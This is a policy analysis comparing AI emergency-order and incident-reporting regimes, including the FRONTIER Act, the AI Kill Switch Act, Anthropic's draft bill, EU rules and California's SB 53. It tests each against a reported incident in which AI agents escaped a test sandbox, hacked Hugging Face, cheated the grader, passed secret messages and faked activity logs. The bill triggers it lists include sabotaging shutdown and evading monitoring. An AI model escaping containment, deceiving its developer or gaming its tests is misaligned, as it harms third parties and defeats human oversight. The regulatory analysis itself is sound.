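The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge instead of the Department of Commerce. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

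According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system that took more than $100 million of computing to train, at US cloud prices, if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days and keep the technical ability to stop their systems. The reporting requirement is a disclosure stage, but a thin one, since descriptions from the bill's sponsors and the press mention no published frameworks or outside audits.

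Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that could trigger an order. They include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. The Homeland Security secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

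Any order must be proportionate. Officials might first order a company to block some users, cut the system's computing power or turn off one ability before ordering a shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself and preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown would not have to destroy the model. Officials could use audits and inspections to check compliance.

The Kill Switch Act's trigger relies mostly on observed behaviour, while the FRONTIER Act's relies on a prediction. Officials can more easily establish that a model has disabled its monitoring than that it is about to cause a catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act also sets lower thresholds for harm than the FRONTIER Act, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But the Kill Switch Act, as Anadolu describes it, is mainly about models that do what nobody intended. The FRONTIER Act explicitly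 covers the danger of a model obediently helping a terrorist design a weapon, even though such a model would not be out of control.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has proposed several versions of its plan. In June 2026, when the company published its legislative framework, Amodei wanted a failed mandatory test to trigger enforcement, so that officials would not have to wait for an incident.

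Anthropic circulated a more cautious draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that the draft would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

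Requiring the government to go to court first protects developers from a hostile official but slows the response. US food and drug officials worked under a similar rule from 1906 to 1938, when they had to go to court to seize a product. The proposed rule might work if a judge could issue a temporary order within hours, as US judges do in other emergencies.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a broader law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would require independent tests, as well as risk assessments before a company trained an advanced model or used it internally, and the government could block models it considered unsafe. Evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access". A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Like the waiting period in the 1938 drug law, this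 delay would give outsiders time to object. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

The proposals differ most in how an order would begin:

| | Trigger | Who decides | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Training, release or internal use |
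| Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or serious harm from unintended conduct | Secretary of Homeland Security | Operation of a covered commercial system, in whole or in part |
| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | A model that meets the test |
| Amodei's November outline | A model that officials consider unsafe after independent tests | Government | An unsafe model |

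### The price of defying an order

The FRONTIER Act would fine a company up to $10 million for each day it defied an emergency order. The maximum under the Kill Switch Act would be $20 million a day.

Whether that would deter a company depends on how much it earns. The revenue figures here are illustrative:

| Annual revenue | Revenue in 30 days | FRONTIER Act fine as a share of it | Kill Switch Act fine as a share of it |
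|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $411 million | 73% | 146% |
| $20 billion | $1,644 million | 18% | 37% |
| $50 billion | $4,110 million | 7% | 15% |

A single model that brought in more than $3.65 billion a year would earn over $10 million a day, enough to cover the FRONTIER Act fine before other costs. Covering the Kill Switch Act fine would take $7.3 billion a year. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, 30 days of fines would come to only 0.6 percent of that revenue under the FRONTIER Act and 1.2 percent under the Kill Switch Act. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, so it grows with the company.

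The FRONTIER Act would also let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the order without having to prove that defiance would do irreparable harm. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. The threat of prison would probably deter executives who might treat fines of $10 million a day as a business expense.

### Whether "imminent" comes too late

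Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act. In its statement on the bill, Fathom (2026) also asked for government to have more ways to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a present risk even if the disaster is not close. The Secretary could then act before anyone had tried to build a weapon, if tests showed that a model gave real help to weapon makers. But a developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more than that, and the Fifth Circuit's 2026 ruling on methylene chloride shows that judges may read such a word narrowly. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by listing findings that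 are sufficient for an order.

A gap would remain even on the broad reading. If a verifier found a developer's safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent risk, it could recommend changes. The developer would have to respond, but the bill's list of punishable violations does not include rejecting the recommendations. The Under Secretary might partly fill this gap with rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

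The 1962 drug law let officials suspend a drug immediately in an emergency, or withdraw it through an ordinary procedure if it no longer met the standard. The FRONTIER Act has only the emergency power. Adding a power to enforce a verifier's recommendations, after a hearing and with time to comply, would let officials deal with many problems before they became emergencies.

### Whether the new office could do the work

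The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set the minimum requirements for frameworks, create the licensing system for verifiers, and define which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The Under Secretary would also have to set up secure reporting channels and review every incident report from a developer. The bill would let the office charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registration.

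NHTSA's failure to use its own data on General Motors shows what can happen when a few poorly trained staff receive more reports than they can read. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this burden by giving most of the technical work to verifiers. Fathom argues that several competing verifiers would keep their methods up to date better than a statute could. GAO would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent.

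Officials would still need the expertise to decide whether a verifier's methods were sound and, in an emergency, whether its warning was right. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, could supply some of that expertise. But few people have the necessary skills, and AI companies can pay them more.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. She said oversight gets harder as models become more powerful because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Both officials and verifiers would face that problem.

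### Models used only inside a company

The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that occur outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a similar event.

The exclusion for testing is sensible because researchers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving, and companies would have a reason to test less if each provoked misbehavior counted as an incident. But the exclusion could apply only while the model stayed inside the test environment. Once the model reached someone else's computers, the company would have to report the incident.

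The FRONTIER Act covers internal use in three ways. Large developers would have to send the government summaries of the risks, normally every three months. Verifiers would assess the largest developers' internal models, and the Secretary could suspend internal use or training. But the bill sets no specific requirements for containing a model during tests. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of its sponsors, sought to add some after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

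### Whether the rules would favour large companies

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that companies might aim only to meet the official standard instead of competing to be safer. The article also argues that the Kill Switch Act would harm competition. Compliance has fixed costs, which a company with $20 billion in revenue can absorb more easily than one with $100 million. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's audit rules burdened small companies most for this reason.

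Neither bill would require a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to file a registration statement, and only verifiers would need licences. The most expensive duty would fall on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so it would burden the leaders more than their challengers. A company in the middle tier would still have to pay for an audit, but the cost should be small compared with the $1 billion or more it has spent on AI.

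Licensing is more likely to limit competition among verifiers. Applicants must be independent of the AI industry, but much of the expertise is within it. If only two or three organisations qualified, revoking one licence could leave developers without a verifier. Anthropic's October draft would have avoided this by requiring no licence, but then the government could not have revoked the licence of an evaluator that approved everything.

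### Whether officials would abuse the power

Thierer thinks a bill like the Kill Switch Act is unlikely to help the government stop a cyberattack in time, and that the shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". An official might threaten a shutdown to win a political concession or to help a rival company. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes this a practical concern.

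The FRONTIER Act's safeguards would make abuse of the Secretary's power to issue orders harder to hide. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, publish final orders, and report twice a year on how the power is used. An official acting in bad faith would also have to put false reasons in writing and defend them at a hearing.

But the threat of an order can influence a developer even if the order is never issued. A provisional order could also harm a developer before a court reviewed it, because losing its main product for 45 days would lose it customers even if the Secretary then dropped the case. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week or two would help more than another report to Congress. This would slow the government little, since the order could stay in force during the review.

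The Commerce Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so the bill provides no independent technical check inside the department. By contrast, the Dodd-Frank Act requires two-thirds of a council of regulators to agree before designating a company like MetLife. A smaller version of that check could require the head of CAISI to agree to any final order, but the Secretary would still act alone for the first 45 days.

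### The fight over state law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress on 16 June to remove that provision.

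The bill that followed would displace fewer laws, but permanently. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI and protect children. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of what the clause targets.

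ARI, the advocacy group that published its own legislative blueprint in August, objected that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws immediately, while a market of federal verifiers would take years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, companies would not have to publish federal safety frameworks until March 2028. The first verifier assessments would be due a year after the government licensed a verifier able to take on the work. In the meantime, the three states could not enforce their own rules in these areas. ARI also criticised the lack of an expiry date.

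ARI was also concerned that loose drafting might displace laws that protect patients and consumers. The incident-reporting clause does go beyond catastrophic risk, since it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". It could displace a state rule requiring developers of medical AI to report errors that harmed patients.

However, the bill does not obviously forbid a state shutdown power like the one California's advisers recommended in November. The three areas do not include emergency orders, and the rule that makes the federal procedure exclusive applies only to federal officials. A developer could still argue in court that a state order conflicted with the federal system.

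The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues for a single national AI rulebook. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Most of the state bills have little to do with catastrophic risk, so their number is weak evidence of the burden from three very similar frontier AI laws.

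The dispute does not follow party lines. In February the White House told Utah's Republican leaders that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee unanimously but died in the Utah Senate. Fiefia later signed the legislators' letter to Congress and unseated a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

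### Trahan's revision

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum. States could keep or pass more protective laws, but federal law would override weaker ones. A state could therefore require incident reports within 48 hours, as California's advisers want, even though the federal deadline was 72 hours. California's present 15-day deadline would be overridden.

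The comparison will sometimes be harder. A state might set a 48-hour deadline but apply it only to incidents that injured someone, which would make its rule stricter than the FRONTIER Act's on time but weaker on coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which law was more protective. Congress could avoid much litigation by having courts compare individual duties instead of whole statutes. A state could then keep its shorter deadline while the federal definition of an incident also applied.

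The revision would go beyond state law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that it would widen incident reporting. Developers would also have to disclose and allow audits of any recursive self-improvement, meaning the largely automated use of AI to build new AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

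### Prospects in Congress

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee in July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the original package could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That timetable looks unlikely because Trahan is rewriting the bill. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

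Lieu still wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. If he fails, he will be better placed to pass it in January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat. He is also drafting a bill that would set a federal floor for testing, audits and disclosure.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans there would have to vote for it. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

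Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and has encouraged it to police itself, according to AP. But the accord he signed in September left room for later legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Disclosure, incident reports and audits have the widest support. Congress would be choosing legislative escalation if it passed those first and left emergency orders for later.

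## The design choices compared and tested on one incident

The table sets out all nine cases. "Binding action" means an order, a new law or another step that a company could not legally ignore.

| Case | Information collected | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Power gained | Time from first evidence to binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents | None for restricting a model | Legislature, by passing another law | State must prove a breach to win a fine | None over models | About 18 months from the July 2026 attack, if an ordinary California bill passes in 2027 |
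| EU AI Act | Technical documents, incidents, answers to requests | Fixed date for the powers; official finding for each use | European Commission | Commission must show that a measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Require safety measures, restrict or withdraw a model, impose fines | About five weeks from the attack's disclosure to formal requests for information; no order yet |
| Washington in 2026 | Voluntary tests; a tip from Amazon | Official finding of a foreign military risk | Commerce Secretary | No hearing; company needs a licence | Bar foreigners from a model | Three days at most |
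| Drugs | Labels; from 1938, safety tests | Disasters, which led to new laws | Congress, then the FDA | Government at first; company since 1938 | Refuse or withdraw approval | Nine months from the first Elixir Sulfanilamide shipments to the 1938 act |
| Vehicles | Complaints, defect and crash reports | Official finding of a defect | NHTSA | Agency must show a severe defect, and its frequency or cause | Order a recall | 11 years to GM's recall; 22 days to California's suspension of Cruise |
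| Chemicals | Notices of new chemicals; signs of risk that companies come across | Official finding of "unreasonable risk" | EPA | EPA, with "substantial evidence" | Restrict or ban | 45 years from the first asbestos plans to the 2024 rule |
| Securities | Audited accounts, certified by executives | Official finding of a false or missing statement | SEC or a court | Mostly the SEC | Stop a sale, suspend trading, punish false reports | Eight months from Enron's admission to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
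| Banking | Quarterly accounts | Capital ratios | Mostly automatic | None beyond the reported ratio | Limit growth and pay, close the bank | At least nine months from a watch list to SVB's closure |
| Federal AI bills | Frameworks, audits, incidents | Imminent risk (FRONTIER Act) or an incident (Kill Switch Act) | A cabinet secretary | Secretary, with "adequate evidence" (FRONTIER Act) | Suspend or restrict a model | Same day in an emergency, on paper |

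The times start and end at different kinds of events, so only large differences are meaningful. The fastest actions came from officials who already had a power and wanted to use it. Congress was slower, even when it moved faster because of public alarm, as it did after the Firestone recall and the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. But the cases of GM's ignition switch and asbestos show that officials can also leave a power unused for decades.

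### A number, an incident, an official finding or a date

Only banking law uses a number to trigger enforcement. Capital ratios helped officials close banks despite pressure to wait, but they did not reflect the losses at SVB. No equally settled measure exists for AI developers, and OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test shows how a score can be misleading. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents involved had already found the right answers by cheating, and the grading software did not check how they had found them. A trigger based on that score would have counted cheating as skill at the set task.

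It is easier to prove that an incident happened than that a forecast is correct. Incidents can also create political support, as when two disasters led Congress to pass drug law reforms it had not passed before. But people have to suffer first, unless the law also counts near misses. Legislators can also overlook slow or scattered harm, as they did with dinitrophenol.

Vehicle and chemicals law both rely on official findings, with very different results. NHTSA can act on a pattern of failures before anyone knows the cause, whereas the EPA had to show that every milder restriction would fail, and it rarely used its power. A finding can cover a danger that nobody foresaw, but officials can use it only if they can realistically meet the legal test.

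Companies can't delay the EU's fixed date by disputing the evidence, but the date isn't tied to when danger appears. Even after its powers take effect on that date, the Commission needs grounds for each order.

A statute can combine these options. The powers could take effect on a set date, a test score or an incident could trigger a mandatory investigation, and a finding could justify the order. Officials would then not have to rely on one test score to decide whether a model should stay in use.

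### Automatic or discretionary action

The banking cases support automatic action as a backstop. Regulators often failed to act on early warnings about failing banks, just as NHTSA failed to act on early warnings about GM's air bags. Because officials had discretion, they could postpone a hard decision without consequences for themselves.

Automatic action can harm a sound company, and it gives companies a reason to manage the number that triggers it. A milder rule would require officials who receive a serious warning either to order something or to explain in writing, by a deadline, why they had not.

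The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but it sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond. An official could leave the referral unread, as NHTSA staff did with most of GM's later reports.

### Agency, court or legislature

Agencies acted fastest in the nine cases, but the June export directive shows what can go wrong when one official decides alone. Anthropic's draft bill would give the decision to a judge. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one.

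Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the shutdown power in Anthropic's draft significantly weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. Bullock added that someone who takes safety seriously might still want a weaker shutdown power if they distrusted the executive branch, because it is the power a hostile president could most easily abuse. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic is more worried about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

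A court can also review an order after an agency has issued it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have to obey at once but could petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The FRONTIER Act would instead make the company wait for a later, final order before going to court, unless it had a constitutional claim. An agency that acted first and went before a judge within days would keep most of its speed.

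The cases give little support to having a legislature handle individual emergencies. Legislators are better placed to set the legal test for using emergency powers and the limits on them, as Congress did in 1962 when it let officials suspend dangerous drugs.

### What happens if nobody decides

Under the 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale if officials did nothing, but since 1962 it has needed their approval. The earlier rule relied on officials spotting the danger in time, while the later one let them block useful drugs by delaying. In banking, closure is the default once a bank falls to the lowest capital level, so anyone who wants to keep it open has to justify it.

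The two federal bills have opposite defaults if the secretary takes no further action after issuing an order. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lapses within 45 days. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security secretary to reconsider. If the secretary hasn't answered five days later, the request fails and the order stands.

The better default depends on how much officials already know. If a developer has reported nothing unusual, letting a release go ahead unless someone objects carries little risk and suits an agency with few staff. After a model has broken out of its test environment, there is a stronger case for keeping it shut down until someone decides it is safe to continue.

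### How an order ends

The June 2026 directive had no stated end, so Anthropic had to negotiate one. California's suspension of Cruise had no end date either, but the company at least knew it had to correct the safety problems. An expiry date also needs a limit on renewals, because otherwise a regulator can keep extending the order, as the SEC did with its repeated trading suspensions.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order has an expiry date and can be lifted earlier if certain conditions are met. A developer can apply to have the order lifted, but after one refusal the Secretary can reject further applications that contain nothing new. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the Kill Switch Act includes neither an expiry date nor conditions for lifting an order, so if the company lost its appeal, the order could remain in force after the danger had passed.

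With expiry dates, officials have to prove their case again every few months, which takes time away from other models. That burden is reasonable for a power to shut down a company's main product. Conditions matter more to a developer that wants to fix the problem, since an expiry date alone gives it a reason to wait.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. AI agents running on the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test. They obtained some private data. There are no reports of deaths or injuries.

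An internal research model drove most of the attack. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release this model. GPT-5.6 Sol, from a family of models that OpenAI had begun releasing in June, played a smaller part. The main dates are:

- **Late May:** an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
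- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security investigation. It repaired the affected system and resumed testing.
- **11 July:** the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **20 and 21 July:** OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, then said so publicly.

It is still unclear how much senior staff knew before July. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour, but only between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, according to Mission Local.

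Two of the five sets of rules, SB 53 and the EU's, were in force at the time. For the other three, the answers show what would have happened if they had been law:

| Rules | Would a report have been due? | Could government have ordered a halt? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not (disputed reading) | No | "causing death or bodily injury"; "designed to elicit this behavior" |
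| EU rules | Probably (disputed reading) | Not in July; possibly since 2 August (disputed reading, unpublished fact) | "serious incident"; "placed on the market" |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, but the deadline is unclear (disputed reading, unpublished fact) | Possibly (disputed reading, unpublished fact) | "loss of control"; "imminent" |
| Kill Switch Act | Probably not (disputed reading) | Probably not (disputed reading) | "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" |
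| Anthropic's draft | Uncertain (depends on how it defines an incident) | Possibly, by a judge (disputed reading, unpublished fact) | "imminent" |

OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it very probably exceeds the computing threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

### California's SB 53

The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but SB 53 covers loss of control only if it is "causing death or bodily injury", so the most obvious ground for a report does not apply. The attack also fell far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm.

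The remaining reporting category is deception. A developer must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against it to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deception.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as falling under that exception. But OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, and "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. On that narrower reading, the exception does not apply, and the dispute is over whether the agents' conduct in the incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", showed a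 materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The state disagreed. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed findings 16 days later, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs. The office later added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

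If a report was due, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to file it. Counted from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. SB 53 gave officials no power to order a halt at any point.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. The bill's audits might have exposed weak containment earlier, though nobody can test that now.

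### The EU rules

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, such as a death or serious harm to property. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote this definition for AI products and never adapted it to models. Stolen data might count as harm to property, but the Code of Practice covers the theft more clearly because it adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it would have had five days to report the breach after becoming aware of it. If it became aware on 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July.

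The main objection is that the research model was never on sale. The Next Web interprets the reporting duty as starting only when a company places a model on the market. The Commission says the duty to reduce systemic risk covers a model's whole life, which would support a duty to report incidents during testing too. The objection is also weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the breach. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, it might have had to report the model's involvement regardless of the research model's status.

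Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Financial Express. The officials did not say whether OpenAI had filed a formal report.

The Commission could not have ordered a halt in July, because its powers began on 2 August. It could now restrict GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU if it found this "necessary and appropriate". Its power over the unsold research model is in doubt for the same reason as the reporting duty.

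### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control of such model" as a reportable incident and requires no injury, damage or sale. The Act's exception for evaluations applies only to deception. The bill does not define loss of control, but a model that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company fits any ordinary meaning of the term. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the clause to cover any escape from a test environment.

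The deadline is harder to settle. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the alarm on 27 June met that test, OpenAI should have reported by 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the 72 hours began on 20 July, the report was due on 23 July, two days after the public announcement. The answer depends on what the on-call staff knew and whether their knowledge counts as the company's.

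To order a halt, the Secretary would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk or make a preliminary determination of one. In late June, the evidence was that agents had got onto the internet and were passing messages, and it would have been hard to argue that this made more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage a "present or impending" risk. The case was much stronger after 11 July, because the agents were attacking a company that many AI developers depend on, but the government did not know that OpenAI's models were responsible.

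By the time OpenAI worked this out, it was already stopping the tests, and it later deactivated the model. The Secretary could still have argued that other models trained in similar ways were dangerous, since an order can cover development and internal use. That argument would depend on details of OpenAI's training that outsiders don't have.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, but the posted text is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced*, 2026). This may explain why the bill's wording fits the attack so badly.

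A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would probably not trigger the emergency power. But the red-teaming exception may not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were outside OpenAI's control. The bill does not define "other structured testing", however, so OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on its test.

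The revenue rule is another obstacle, because a covered company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model involved, the rule excludes the research model and probably GPT-5.6 Sol, which was too new to have earned anything in 2025. That reading would also exclude almost every new model in its first year on sale. A looser reading would count OpenAI's older products as the same technology.

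The Homeland Security secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, so officials could fix the revenue problem by rule. The bill does not give them that power over the definition of an incident, which contains the testing exclusion.

If the attack did count, the government would have had more freedom to act than under the FRONTIER Act. The secretary would have had to find only that a covered incident had occurred, not that a catastrophe was imminent. The secretary could then have ordered any proportionate measure, including a shutdown.

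### Anthropic's draft bill

Whether Anthropic's draft would have required OpenAI to report the attack depends on how the draft defines an incident. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), on which the draft is based, recommends SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If the draft also required an injury, as SB 53 does, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the attack. If it counted any loss of control, as the FRONTIER Act does, OpenAI would have had to report it.

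CNA reports that the draft would separately require independent evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. An evaluator visiting OpenAI might have noticed the escapes in June but would have seen none in April.

A judge could have halted the model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The draft lists both a cyberattack and escape from a developer's control as possible causes of such harm, so the dispute would again have been about whether the risk was "imminent". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the aim was to block models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, with an evaluator's assessment to support the decision (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).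 The research model might well have met that description, but the government would have needed the assessment first.

### The answers with one fact changed

Each column below changes one fact and leaves the others as they were:

| Rules | The escape causes one death | The research model is already on sale | The agents escape during ordinary work, not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Report due; still no power to halt | No change | Report more likely; still no power to halt |
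| EU rules | Clearly a serious incident; dispute over unsold models remains | Report due; since 2 August, a restriction is possible | No change |
| FRONTIER Act | Report already due; slightly stronger case for a halt | No change | No change |
| Kill Switch Act | No change | No change, because the testing exclusion still applies | No change unless the company also passes the revenue test |
| Anthropic's draft | Report due if it follows SB 53; no clear change on a halt | No change | No clear change |

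A single death would matter most in California, where it would have entitled the state to a report. That entitlement would have depended on luck, since OpenAI's mistakes would have been the same. The Kill Switch Act would still not apply, because its testing exclusion comes first and its separate test for unintended harm starts at ten deaths. The Act would clearly cover the attack only if the agents had escaped during ordinary use and the model had also earned enough the year before.

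A sale would matter most in Europe, where it would end the dispute about unreleased models. None of the results under the American rules depends on a sale alone. The results under the FRONTIER Act would change least if the facts were different, because the bill covers internal use and counts an escape as an incident regardless of its consequences.

### A narrower order

In early July, OpenAI had found a problem, repaired one system and started testing again. Within days the agents were back on the internet. An order to keep that series of tests suspended until someone outside the team had checked the containment might have prevented the attack, whereas shutting down the whole model would have been more than the situation required.

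None of the five sets of rules clearly provides for this when the known risk is not catastrophic. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict part of a model's use, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can order mitigation. NHTSA's approach to defects comes closer, since the agency can act on a pattern of failures without predicting how many people the next failure will hurt.

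Such a power would slow research, and the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California suggest that a regulator could easily have too many cases. A workable rule might require the developer to pause the affected test and report the escape, then allow the test to resume after a few days unless the regulator objected. This would apply the 1938 drug law's default to a much smaller decision.

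It would still depend on someone recognising the danger. OpenAI's staff saw the alert on 27 June and let the test continue, and an official reading it might have agreed with them.
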